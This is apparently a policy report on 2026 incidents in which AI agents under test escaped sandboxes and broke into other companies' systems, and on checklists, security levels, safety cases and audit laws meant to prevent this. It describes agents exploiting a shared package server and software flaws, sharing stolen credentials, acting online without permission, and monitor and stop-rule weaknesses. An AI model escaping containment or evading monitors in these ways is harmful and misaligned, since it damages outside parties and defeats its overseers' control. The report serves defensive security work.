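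Meta announced in August that a wrong setting at Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The NPR journalist Huo called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" (*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, 2026), so this case adds little detail. It did add to the political pressure, as the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta in response, calling for federal containment requirements.

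Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test at Irregular in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. A regulator who counted public disclosures in August would therefore have recorded no incident at Google. Google said Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had thought a public announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular said the cause was the same as in the incidents affecting other developers, and that it had fixed all known problems.

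### Which checks would have helped

The failures fall into four kinds, and a single case can involve more than one. The ratings in the table are inferences from the companies' accounts, not trial results.

| Failure | Where | Pre-run checklist | Annual audit | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting | Irregular | Likely to help, if it includes a connection test | Probably too infrequent | Likely to help |
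| Unknown software flaw | OpenAI | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Likely to limit the damage |
| Shared service that undid isolation | OpenAI | Unlikely to help | Might have helped | Might have helped |
| Alarm without a stop rule | OpenAI | Likely to help, if used for alarms and restarts | Likely to help | Little help without a rule |

Anthropic attributes a different kind of incident to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took unauthorised actions online. Checking that the sandbox was closed would have been pointless. The useful safeguards would have been clear limits on what the model could do and a monitor able to stop it.

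#### A wrong setting

A checklist could have prevented the break-ins from Irregular's environment, but only if someone had tested the connection. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the environment was closed, so an employee of either could have honestly signed a statement that it was. A connection test just before the run would probably have exposed the mistake within seconds. Anthropic also concludes that checking every internet route beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

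Testing the connection would have been a far more efficient way to find the fault than reading records of past runs, because the connection was presumably open in many runs in which the model never used it. An auditor who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six break-ins. For a 95 percent chance, she would have had to read about 55,000.

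If the setting was wrong from April until late July, an annual audit on a random date would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of taking place during that period. The auditor would also have had to visit Irregular, because an audit confined to any one developer's own computers would have missed Irregular's mistake. The mistake affected at least three developers, so a single check at Irregular could have protected all three.

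Before a test, staff could search for each invented name it uses to see whether the name belongs to anyone. This simpler check might have prevented some of the harm even with the connection open. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the made-up company the model had to attack shared its name with a real website. The same coincidence led to one of Gemini's break-ins, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

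#### An unknown software flaw

A checklist item confirming that the package server had the latest updates would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting out, because they used weaknesses that the server's maker did not know about. An update check might have helped on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known flaw to extend their access inside OpenAI's network, if a fix was available by then.

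OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident and considered it sound. Hired attackers might have found the flaws, but they would have had to match more than a thousand agents that worked for days and shared their discoveries. Containment tests would be more realistic if the attackers included the model the sandbox has to contain.

Monitoring can work without advance knowledge of the flaw because it can react to what agents do after they use it. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It reports that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is a favourable test. OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation, and if the present system includes those improvements, detecting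 the same incident is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

A pre-run check that set aside tasks staff could not show to be solvable might also have given agents less reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 were 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Excluding such tasks would make the evaluation less informative, because solving a task that no model has solved before shows a jump in ability, and some of the 198 may have had legitimate solutions.

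#### A shared service that undid isolation

The package server was itself a safety measure that let agents install software without contacting public websites directly, and companies in many industries use such servers for that reason. The ExploitGym sandboxes would have passed a checklist that covered only direct internet access, so the checklist would also have had to cover indirect routes.

An audit suits this kind of failure better than a pre-run checklist, because the weakness lay in a design that changed little between runs. An auditor with a network diagram could have traced the route from sandbox to server to internet at any time before May. She might not have called it a fault, because the arrangement was deliberate and existing security standards were not written for AI training. She would more likely have objected to the shared password, because limiting what each account can do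 is a basic requirement even for small businesses. But the agents still got out after OpenAI removed that password in early July.

Monitoring the sandboxes' connections might have revealed little, because agents were supposed to contact the package server. Monitoring for unusual traffic between the server and the internet would have been more useful.

#### An alarm without a stop rule

OpenAI had the warning it needed on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but let the run continue. More monitoring would not have changed that decision. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, emphasizes this part of the case. That reading seems right, although stopping the run would not have fixed the flaws in the package server.

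A read-and-do list for alarms could have left less to discretion. It might have required staff to stop any run in which agents communicated through an unapproved channel, and to tell a named manager. Another list could have governed the restart on 7 July, including a check on whether anyone in the company had recently seen agents reach the internet without permission. A team had seen this in May, and its answer would have given the leaders of the July response a reason to look for other routes before resuming.

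An auditor could have asked to see such a rule before the incident and found that none existed. The auditor could also have staged a violation to see whether staff stopped the run or only recorded the alert.

Strict stop rules are hard to maintain because alarms are often false, particularly in tests that ask agents to carry out attacks. Suppose a monitor had watched Anthropic's 141,006 runs and wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000. It would have produced about 141 false alarms alongside six real ones, and with 96 percent of alarms false, staff would soon be tempted to ignore them. In a related problem during training, Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so models kept training on those tasks for too long.

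### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and announced new monitoring rules on 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof, since on 27 June the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it.

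The rule still allows up to an hour between detection and a pause. On 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's live credentials with one another only 29 minutes after uploading a malicious file to the site. OpenAI expects the monitors to catch agents at an earlier stage, which would make the hour matter less. The company is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if staff did not respond.

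The new rule's effect also depends heavily on what staff may call a false alarm. In June they correctly attributed the scanning to agents in a hacking test. Under the new rule, a tired engineer could reach the same conclusion and classify the alert as false because the test was meant to involve hacking. OpenAI says it is defining which behaviours require escalation and clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. An auditor could later compare the times of alerts, decisions and pauses, which would be a good process measure because it is hard to satisfy with a signature alone.

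To address the weaknesses in its network, OpenAI is also moving high-risk code into more strongly isolated sandboxes with two independent layers of network restrictions, and isolating or replacing the services that the sandboxes share. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack. Some items OpenAI lists under "Changes made" are still in development, including the tools for shutting down evaluations across the company, so an auditor would have to record those items as plans.

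Anthropic went further towards automatic stopping. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the delay in OpenAI's rule, but each false alarm spoils a test run, so Anthropic has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

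The company also acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the settings of the test environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices close to a pre-run checklist:

- confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, unless the test needs it
- have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox
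- confirm that each task is solvable in principle
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions and not as claims about the environment
- monitor the run continuously and end it if the model goes outside those limits

Some evidence supports giving the model clear limits. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, including directions to stay within bounds. The experiments do not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software, and OpenAI ran them itself.

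Nobody outside the companies has yet shown that the changes work. When Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it found several wrong settings that models had made use of. That is mildly encouraging, though it also means Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake that led to the Irregular incidents. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident, according to ETV Bharat.

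OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for their review, but their agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt explains that they did not assess whether the safeguards or planned repairs were effective, and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes of an incident. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

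## What a checklist for AI infrastructure would contain

After the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose its own additional safeguards. A regulator would need one list for all developers. Many items could come from general security standards, and others from newer work on AI clusters, much of which builds on five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. The choice of items is based on incidents and expert judgement, not trials.

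### Gaps in general standards

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls, many with blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires an organisation to stop data from leaving without permission and to test this, but lets it choose how often to test. ISO/IEC 27001 is mainly about management. To get a certificate, a company needs a working process for identifying its security risks and choosing controls to deal with them, so two AI developers could hold the same certificate and have quite different safeguards. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's own controls meet general criteria, such as security and confidentiality.

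The Foundation for American Innovation compared these standards and several others with the needs of a single-owner data centre that only trains frontier models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for, and recommended building on them. Its criticisms concern how AI training differs from those settings.

Ordinary standards concentrate on traffic entering or leaving a data centre, so they help less against an intruder who is already inside and moves along the uninspected links between accelerators or through the management plane. Firmware is a related weakness. Accelerators, network cards and switches each run their own, and buyers have little power to demand changes because so few companies make this equipment.

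The standards also do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, so a developer can treat a checkpoint as an ordinary backup and protect it less well than the finished model. There is no shared vocabulary for incidents such as checkpoint tampering, which would make it hard for a regulator to compare companies' reports.

Detection is difficult because monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with a cluster's traffic. Isolating a cluster in response to an alarm is also expensive. If it has 100,000 accelerators that each cost $2 an hour to run, isolating it wastes $200,000 an hour, so an engineer who wasn't sure the alarm was real would hesitate. Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that a well-equipped spy can read from outside the room. Data centre standards rarely require enough shielding to prevent this, except for classified work.

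Guo and Tomlinson warn that in a shared data centre, if an accelerator's memory is not properly cleared after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Training one model across several sites also exposes internal traffic to interception on the long-distance links between them.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines security levels by the attacker a system should withstand. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and then listed the minimum measures they thought each level would need. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

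| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying | 2 |
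| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights | 8 |

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but not on those for the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator could therefore defend a checklist based on SL2 as the field's consensus, but would have to take sides in these disagreements to base one on SL4.

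RAND says its measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. They also cover only the theft or copying of weights, so a developer could reach a high security level and still have a sandbox that models can escape from. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

### Work built on the levels

Researchers later extended the scale to other assets and threats. Another RAND report defines five matching levels for algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes three levels of protection against people who tamper with a model, for example by training it to secretly serve them. The upper two correspond to SL4 and SL5.

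*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft, is the most detailed attempt to turn a security level into requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff from leading AI developers. As a control overlay on SP 800-53, it fills in some of the catalogue's blanks and adds guidance for AI systems. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, because the group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

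Under the draft, a developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay inside that network in "weight enclaves", each of which sits in a single building and runs only approved, signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights out would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 185 days under a limit of 1 megabit a second. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first, which usually reduces the model's quality, would cut this to about 46 days. A link of 1 megabit a second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for a developer's own researchers. A public service that produced 10 million tokens a second would need 320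 times as much capacity, and a thief who took over that link could copy the uncompressed weights in about 14 hours.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and did almost no harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and damaging. Judging by the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different system. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they have not yet specified a speed limit.

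The same trade-off affects systems that serve customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that companies could use proven technology to build highly protected data centres for running models. But their limited connections and fixed software would make them better suited to national security or emergency services than to a general chatbot.

The SL5 draft has two weaknesses as a model for a mandatory list. Thiergart and colleagues left out measures aimed specifically at misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend), although they expect defences against spies to help. They also let a developer's own security chief certify its buildings, and say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. The experience of American defence suppliers that scored themselves is a reason to doubt that it does.

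NIST is writing its own overlays, but slowly. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned overlays, including one for AI developers. The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order on what federal agencies call AI. The latest draft on the project page is still an outline from January 2026. It covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts or classifies, rather than frontier models.

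In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the "moderate" set of SP 800-53 controls. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the stricter "high" set, which seems more suitable where the likely thief is a foreign state. NIST says the overlays are voluntary.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published a method for choosing and assessing NIST controls according to the threats an AI system faces (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025, *SAFE-AI*). *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, suggested that NIST write a standard for AI data centres. NIST held a workshop in July 2026 as part of its effort to develop such standards, but this work has not yet produced a standard that an auditor could apply to a frontier developer.

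### A sample list

The table is an untested example of what a checklist could contain. The conditions come from the sources or are based on them, but most of the tests, frequencies and consequences are suggestions that a regulator would have to try out.

| Part | Condition | Evidence | Who tests, and how often | What stops if it fails | Source of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, is on a listed server | A scan of servers and staff laptops matches the list | Software, daily; outside auditor, a random sample each quarter | Use of the unlisted copy | RAND; Foundation for American Innovation |
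| Weight storage | Exporting weights needs two people's approval | An attempted export with one approval fails | Outside auditor, each quarter | All exports of weights | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Weight storage | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights | Measured speed of a transfer of dummy data | Hired attackers, twice a year and after any change to the link | The outbound link | Thiergart and colleagues |
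| Management plane | Office and research machines cannot reach the management network | Connection attempts from both kinds of machine fail | Software, daily; hired attackers, yearly | Remote administration | Foundation for American Innovation |
| Management plane | Accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed | Attestation reports match approved versions, and sample chips reject unsigned firmware | Software, at every start; outside auditor, a sample of each delivery | The affected machine's access to weights | Thiergart and colleagues |
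| Management plane | Machines that use the weights run only approved, signed code | A harmless unsigned program fails to run | Outside auditor, monthly and without warning | New jobs on those machines | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Test sandboxes | The sandbox has no direct or indirect route to the internet beyond those in the test plan | Probes from inside the sandbox fail to reach an outside server | Staff from another team, before each run; software, during it | The run | Adapted from Anthropic's practices for testers |
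| Test sandboxes | The model has tried to escape under supervision and failed | A full record of the attempt | Security staff from another team, for each new model or sandbox version | Tests of that model in that sandbox | Anthropic's practices for testers |
| Test sandboxes | A monitor ends the run if the model breaks its limits | A planted violation ends a run | Outside auditor, monthly and without warning | All runs that depend on the monitor | Anthropic's practices for testers |
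| Serving systems | The gateway records requests and answers, and limits each account's use | The auditor's marked requests appear in the log, and excess requests fail | Outside auditor using ordinary accounts, monthly | New accounts, until the fault is fixed | Guo and Tomlinson |
| Serving systems | A named person has approved the exact model version in use | The running version's hash matches the approved one | Software, hourly; outside auditor, at each major release | The unapproved version, which the last approved one replaces | Guo and Tomlinson |
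| Emergency shutdown | Staff on duty can end any run and cut its connections within a set time, without a manager's permission | A timed drill on a real run | Outside auditor, once a quarter at a time staff do not know | New high-risk runs, until a drill succeeds | Adapted from OpenAI's August 2026 rule on alerts |
| Emergency shutdown | Two people approve each restart after searching for related incidents | Signed approvals and the results of the search | Internal audit, at every restart | The run, which stays off | Adapted from Guo and Tomlinson |

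A team starting a test would confirm only the sandbox conditions, so it would have a short list to read instead of all 13 lines. The other conditions apply at different times, such as an export of weights or a restart, or depend on background software.

Most of the evidence comes from trying to do what the control is supposed to prevent. Even the simplest condition may catch real faults. *Security*, an undated talk by the SL5 draft's lead author, reported that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. RAND rules this out from SL2 upwards, so a developer that does it fails a test that nearly all the experts supported.

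When a check fails, the response should affect only the systems that pose a danger. If one machine has the wrong firmware, disconnecting that machine protects the weights. Stopping the whole cluster would waste a great deal of money and give staff a strong reason to hide the next failure. A serving system that is running an unapproved model version should revert to the last approved version rather than shut down, because customers may depend on it.

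The two shutdown conditions have the weakest basis in published standards. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions, but their example is a company that accidentally releases the wrong model, and they do not discuss how quickly staff should be able to stop a dangerous run. The case for them rests mainly on the 2026 incidents.

A regulator would also have to set numbers that the sources don't specify. For example, Thiergart and colleagues require developers to test whether data can leave, but let them decide how often. If developers also set their own deadlines for shutdown drills, one might pass by shutting down within five minutes and another by shutting down within a day.

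The sample leaves out staff vetting, buildings and the supply chain, which a complete list would have to cover. It also deliberately leaves out one requirement of the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on their models, but admit that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Screening is still worth doing, but a tick beside "data screened" would mean only that someone had run an unreliable test, and readers might take it to mean that the data was safe.

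### Why layers must be independent

RAND requires several security layers at the higher levels because any one of them may fail. If two layers each fail to stop 1 percent of attacks, and their failures are independent, both will fail against one attack in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a stolen password that works on both systems. Both layers then fail from this shared cause in 0.1 percent of attacks. The remaining failures, 0.9 percent for each layer, coincide by chance in another 0.008 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, roughly 11 times the figure for independent layers.

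Adding layers does not help much if they all have the same weakness, such as depending on the same password. With eight layers, a shared cause that disables all of them still lets the attacker through in 0.1 percent of attacks. If the developer instead keeps two layers and reduces the proportion of failures that come from shared causes from a tenth to a hundredth, the attacker gets through in about 0.02 percent of attacks, or about one fifth as often.

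Real attackers would probably do better than these simplified figures suggest. An attacker who finds a flaw in one system will look for the same flaw in the next, so the share of failures with a common cause is likely to be higher for attacks than for accidents. A capable model trying to escape a sandbox could search in the same way.

Buying from different suppliers can reduce shared causes of failure. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between sites. If one manufacturer's firmware had a flaw, the other device would still work. However, NIST warns that more varied equipment is harder to manage and can lead to mistakes. Different brands may also contain the same open-source software, in which case buying both would not remove a weakness in that software.

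An auditor can look for shared causes of failure by listing what each layer depends on, including its passwords, administrators, suppliers and software, and comparing the lists. She can also switch off one layer in a safe test and see whether the other stops a planted violation. At OpenAI, a list of dependencies would have shown that many ExploitGym sandboxes shared a password.

A checklist should also cover monitoring. If a developer uses a copy of the model under test to monitor for bad behaviour, the copy may have the same blind spots as the original. Using a different company's model would reduce that risk, although models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes.

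Layers also protect only the route they are on. RAND points out that even a very secure system fails if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Suppose a thief has five routes to the weights. Strong layers reduce the chance of success to 0.01 percent on each of four routes, but the fifth, a research server, has a 1 percent chance. A thief who tries all five has about a 1.04 percent chance of success, nearly all of it from the server. The developer would gain almost nothing from improving the other four routes, which is a good argument for starting the sample list with an inventory of copies.

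### Fixed lists and safety cases

A goal-based rule states what a developer must achieve but, unlike a fixed list of required actions, leaves the method open. For example, a rule might require that no model under test enter an outside system without permission. Regulators often combine such rules with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

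A safety case for a hacking evaluation might begin with the claim that the agents in it cannot harm any outside system. The developer would divide this into narrower claims, for example that the sandbox has no route out and that a monitor would end the run if an agent found one. It would support each claim with evidence, such as failed attempts to find a route out and tests of whether the monitor catches planted violations, and explain why the narrower claims together establish the first. A reviewer could dispute the evidence or look for a possibility the argument omits, such as an agent that disables the monitor before leaving.

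RAND warns that under a flexible framework, companies can reach wildly different conclusions about how much security they need, and a company that follows the framework may still be insecure. It also warns that a prescriptive framework can lead a company to focus on the listed measures instead of its own weaknesses. RAND's levels are a compromise, because they state a goal and then suggest measures for reaching it.

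The strongest argument for fixed lists is that ordinary mistakes are common and checking for them takes little judgement. A probe would have found the open internet connection at Irregular, with no need for a long written argument. A list also makes enforcement easier. If the rule requires two approvals for every export of weights and a developer accepted only one, a regulator can prove the violation without arguing about whether the developer's security was adequate overall.

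Safety cases are most useful where nobody yet knows the right safeguard. A good one would have required OpenAI to explain why every service its agents could reach was harmless, and a sceptical reviewer would probably have asked about the package server. That might not have been enough, because OpenAI wrongly believed the sandbox was sound and could have repeated the mistake in its safety case.

Rapid change affects both approaches. A list can quickly become outdated, especially if it contains numbers. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first known attack using it has fallen sharply since 2018, so a rule that allows a month for updates may already be too slow. A goal such as "keep models out of other people's systems" lasts longer because it would still make sense after a complete change of hardware. But a safety case describes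 a particular system, so each major change to that system could invalidate part of the argument. Experts need days or weeks to reread the argument, compared with the seconds it takes to repeat a connection test.

A checklist usually takes less work to review than a safety case. The burden on developers depends on what it lists. An isolated network might be reasonable for a company whose model could automate AI research, but absurd for a small firm with a modest model. RAND's study of US security regimes warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and keep small firms out. Safety cases adjust more easily to the risk but need skilled reviewers. If each review occupied four experts for three months, and five developers each submitted three cases a year, the reviews would take 15 person-years of work annually. That is feasible, but the field has only a few hundred specialists,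 who also have models to test. They could not keep up if every hacking evaluation needed its own case.

**Delay** is the developers' most likely objection to safety cases, because a release could wait months while reviewers and engineers argued. A regulator could reduce the delay by reviewing the general design in advance and then only the changes. Lists can also cause long delays when they require equipment that does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether accelerators with all the security features in their draft will be available in time. If a law required those features now, no developer could comply, and the regulator would have to stop the industry or exempt everyone.

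**False confidence** is a risk with both checklists and safety cases. People may assume that a complete checklist means a safe system, when it covers only the dangers its writers thought of. The people who write a safety case usually want approval and can select evidence that supports it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded in 2006 and killed 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work largely as paperwork.

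An outside reviewer reduces this risk only if she can look beyond what the company presents. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could itself become a box-ticking exercise. They want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only checking a company against the criteria it chose, and to change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected.

No study appears to compare fixed lists with safety cases at AI developers, so the choice depends on argument. The best arguments for each apply to different problems, which is a reason to use both. A regulator could require every developer it covers to follow a short fixed list, and require a safety case only for the riskiest activities, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards removed.

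The safety case could then supply extra items for the checklist. Every safety case depends on assumptions, many of which are easy to test. If one assumption is that the package server can contact only three approved websites, a program can try to reach a fourth from that server before each run. If the attempt succeeds, the assumption is false and the run does not start.

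## Laws and commitments that require audits of AI developers

No law yet requires an AI developer to follow a fixed list of infrastructure controls like the sample above. Most of the new laws require a developer to publish its own safety plan and follow it. Illinois is the first US state to also require a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. Nobody has yet measured the effect of any of these rules.

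### The laws, the bill and the accord

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same template as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither state requires an audit, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out.

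Illinois added an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to verification. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties take effect in January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The audit terms discussed below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber passed before the bill became law. Law firms' summaries of the signed act give the same dates and penalties.

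In September 2026 California decided to regulate AI auditors but did not require developers to hire them. The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising auditors as "independent verification organizations". An earlier draft would also have created a standards commission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The companion law, *AB 1405* (summarised by CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only auditors on the register may audit an AI company's compliance with California law.

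The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks and to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do so. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

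In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. As of September, the bill had not moved beyond referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, the bill will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, consider it unclear what form AI legislation will take.

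President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties, auditor qualifications or duty to publish, according to National Law Review.

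Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to a White House statement reported by Reuters, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has set its standards, and could use that month to learn the systems but not to judge compliance.

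| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53, New York RAISE | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act (bill) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million yearly revenue | Same | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations, in tiers by revenue and spending | Six signatories |
| Standard | Own framework and the law's other duties | Own framework | The Act's duties, with the code as a guide | Own framework; for the largest, also its adequacy | Own controls |
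| Auditor | Developer chooses | None required | Commission or its appointed experts | Developer chooses; the largest need a licensed one | Company chooses |
| Access | Necessary materials | No audit | Documents and the model | Materials, records, staff and systems | Not specified |
| Frequency | Yearly | No audit | When the Commission decides | Yearly; for the largest, also at least every six months | Not specified |
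| Publication | Summary and redacted audit report | Framework and model reports | Summaries, where needed | Summary and redacted audit report | None required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | California: $1 million per violation; New York: $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | None |
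| Infrastructure | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Model and physical infrastructure | Nonpublic weights | Models entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Partly, through duties that apply during development | Yes | Training is covered |

### Which developers must comply

Illinois exempts any developer whose group earned $500 million or less in the previous calendar year, however much it spends on AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit of any developer that, over 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Stricter duties would apply above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

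The federal bill would require an audit of a company that earned $100 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI, but Illinois would not. Neither would require an audit of a laboratory that sold nothing, even if it had trained a very capable model and used it internally. Revenue is easy to verify but poorly predicts how much damage a stolen or escaped model could do.

### What the auditor measures against

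Under the Illinois law, an auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. If a developer commits to a connection test before every sandbox run, the auditor can look for runs without one, but a commitment only to "appropriate isolation" leaves the auditor little to check. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise less.

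The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The auditor can therefore criticise weak arrangements even when the framework allows them, but the law does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of passage. A very large developer would also need an independent verification organisation to judge both whether its safeguards were good enough and whether it followed them. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

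That test could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass, even though most of the benefits might go to the company and its customers while other people bore the loss. The verifier would also have to estimate a probability for which there is almost no data, which is much harder than checking whether a sandbox can reach the internet.

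Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation defends this flexibility, arguing that licensing verifiers is better than writing detailed technical standards into law because models and good practice keep changing. His argument, like the one for safety cases, is stronger for unfamiliar risks than for basic controls such as connection tests.

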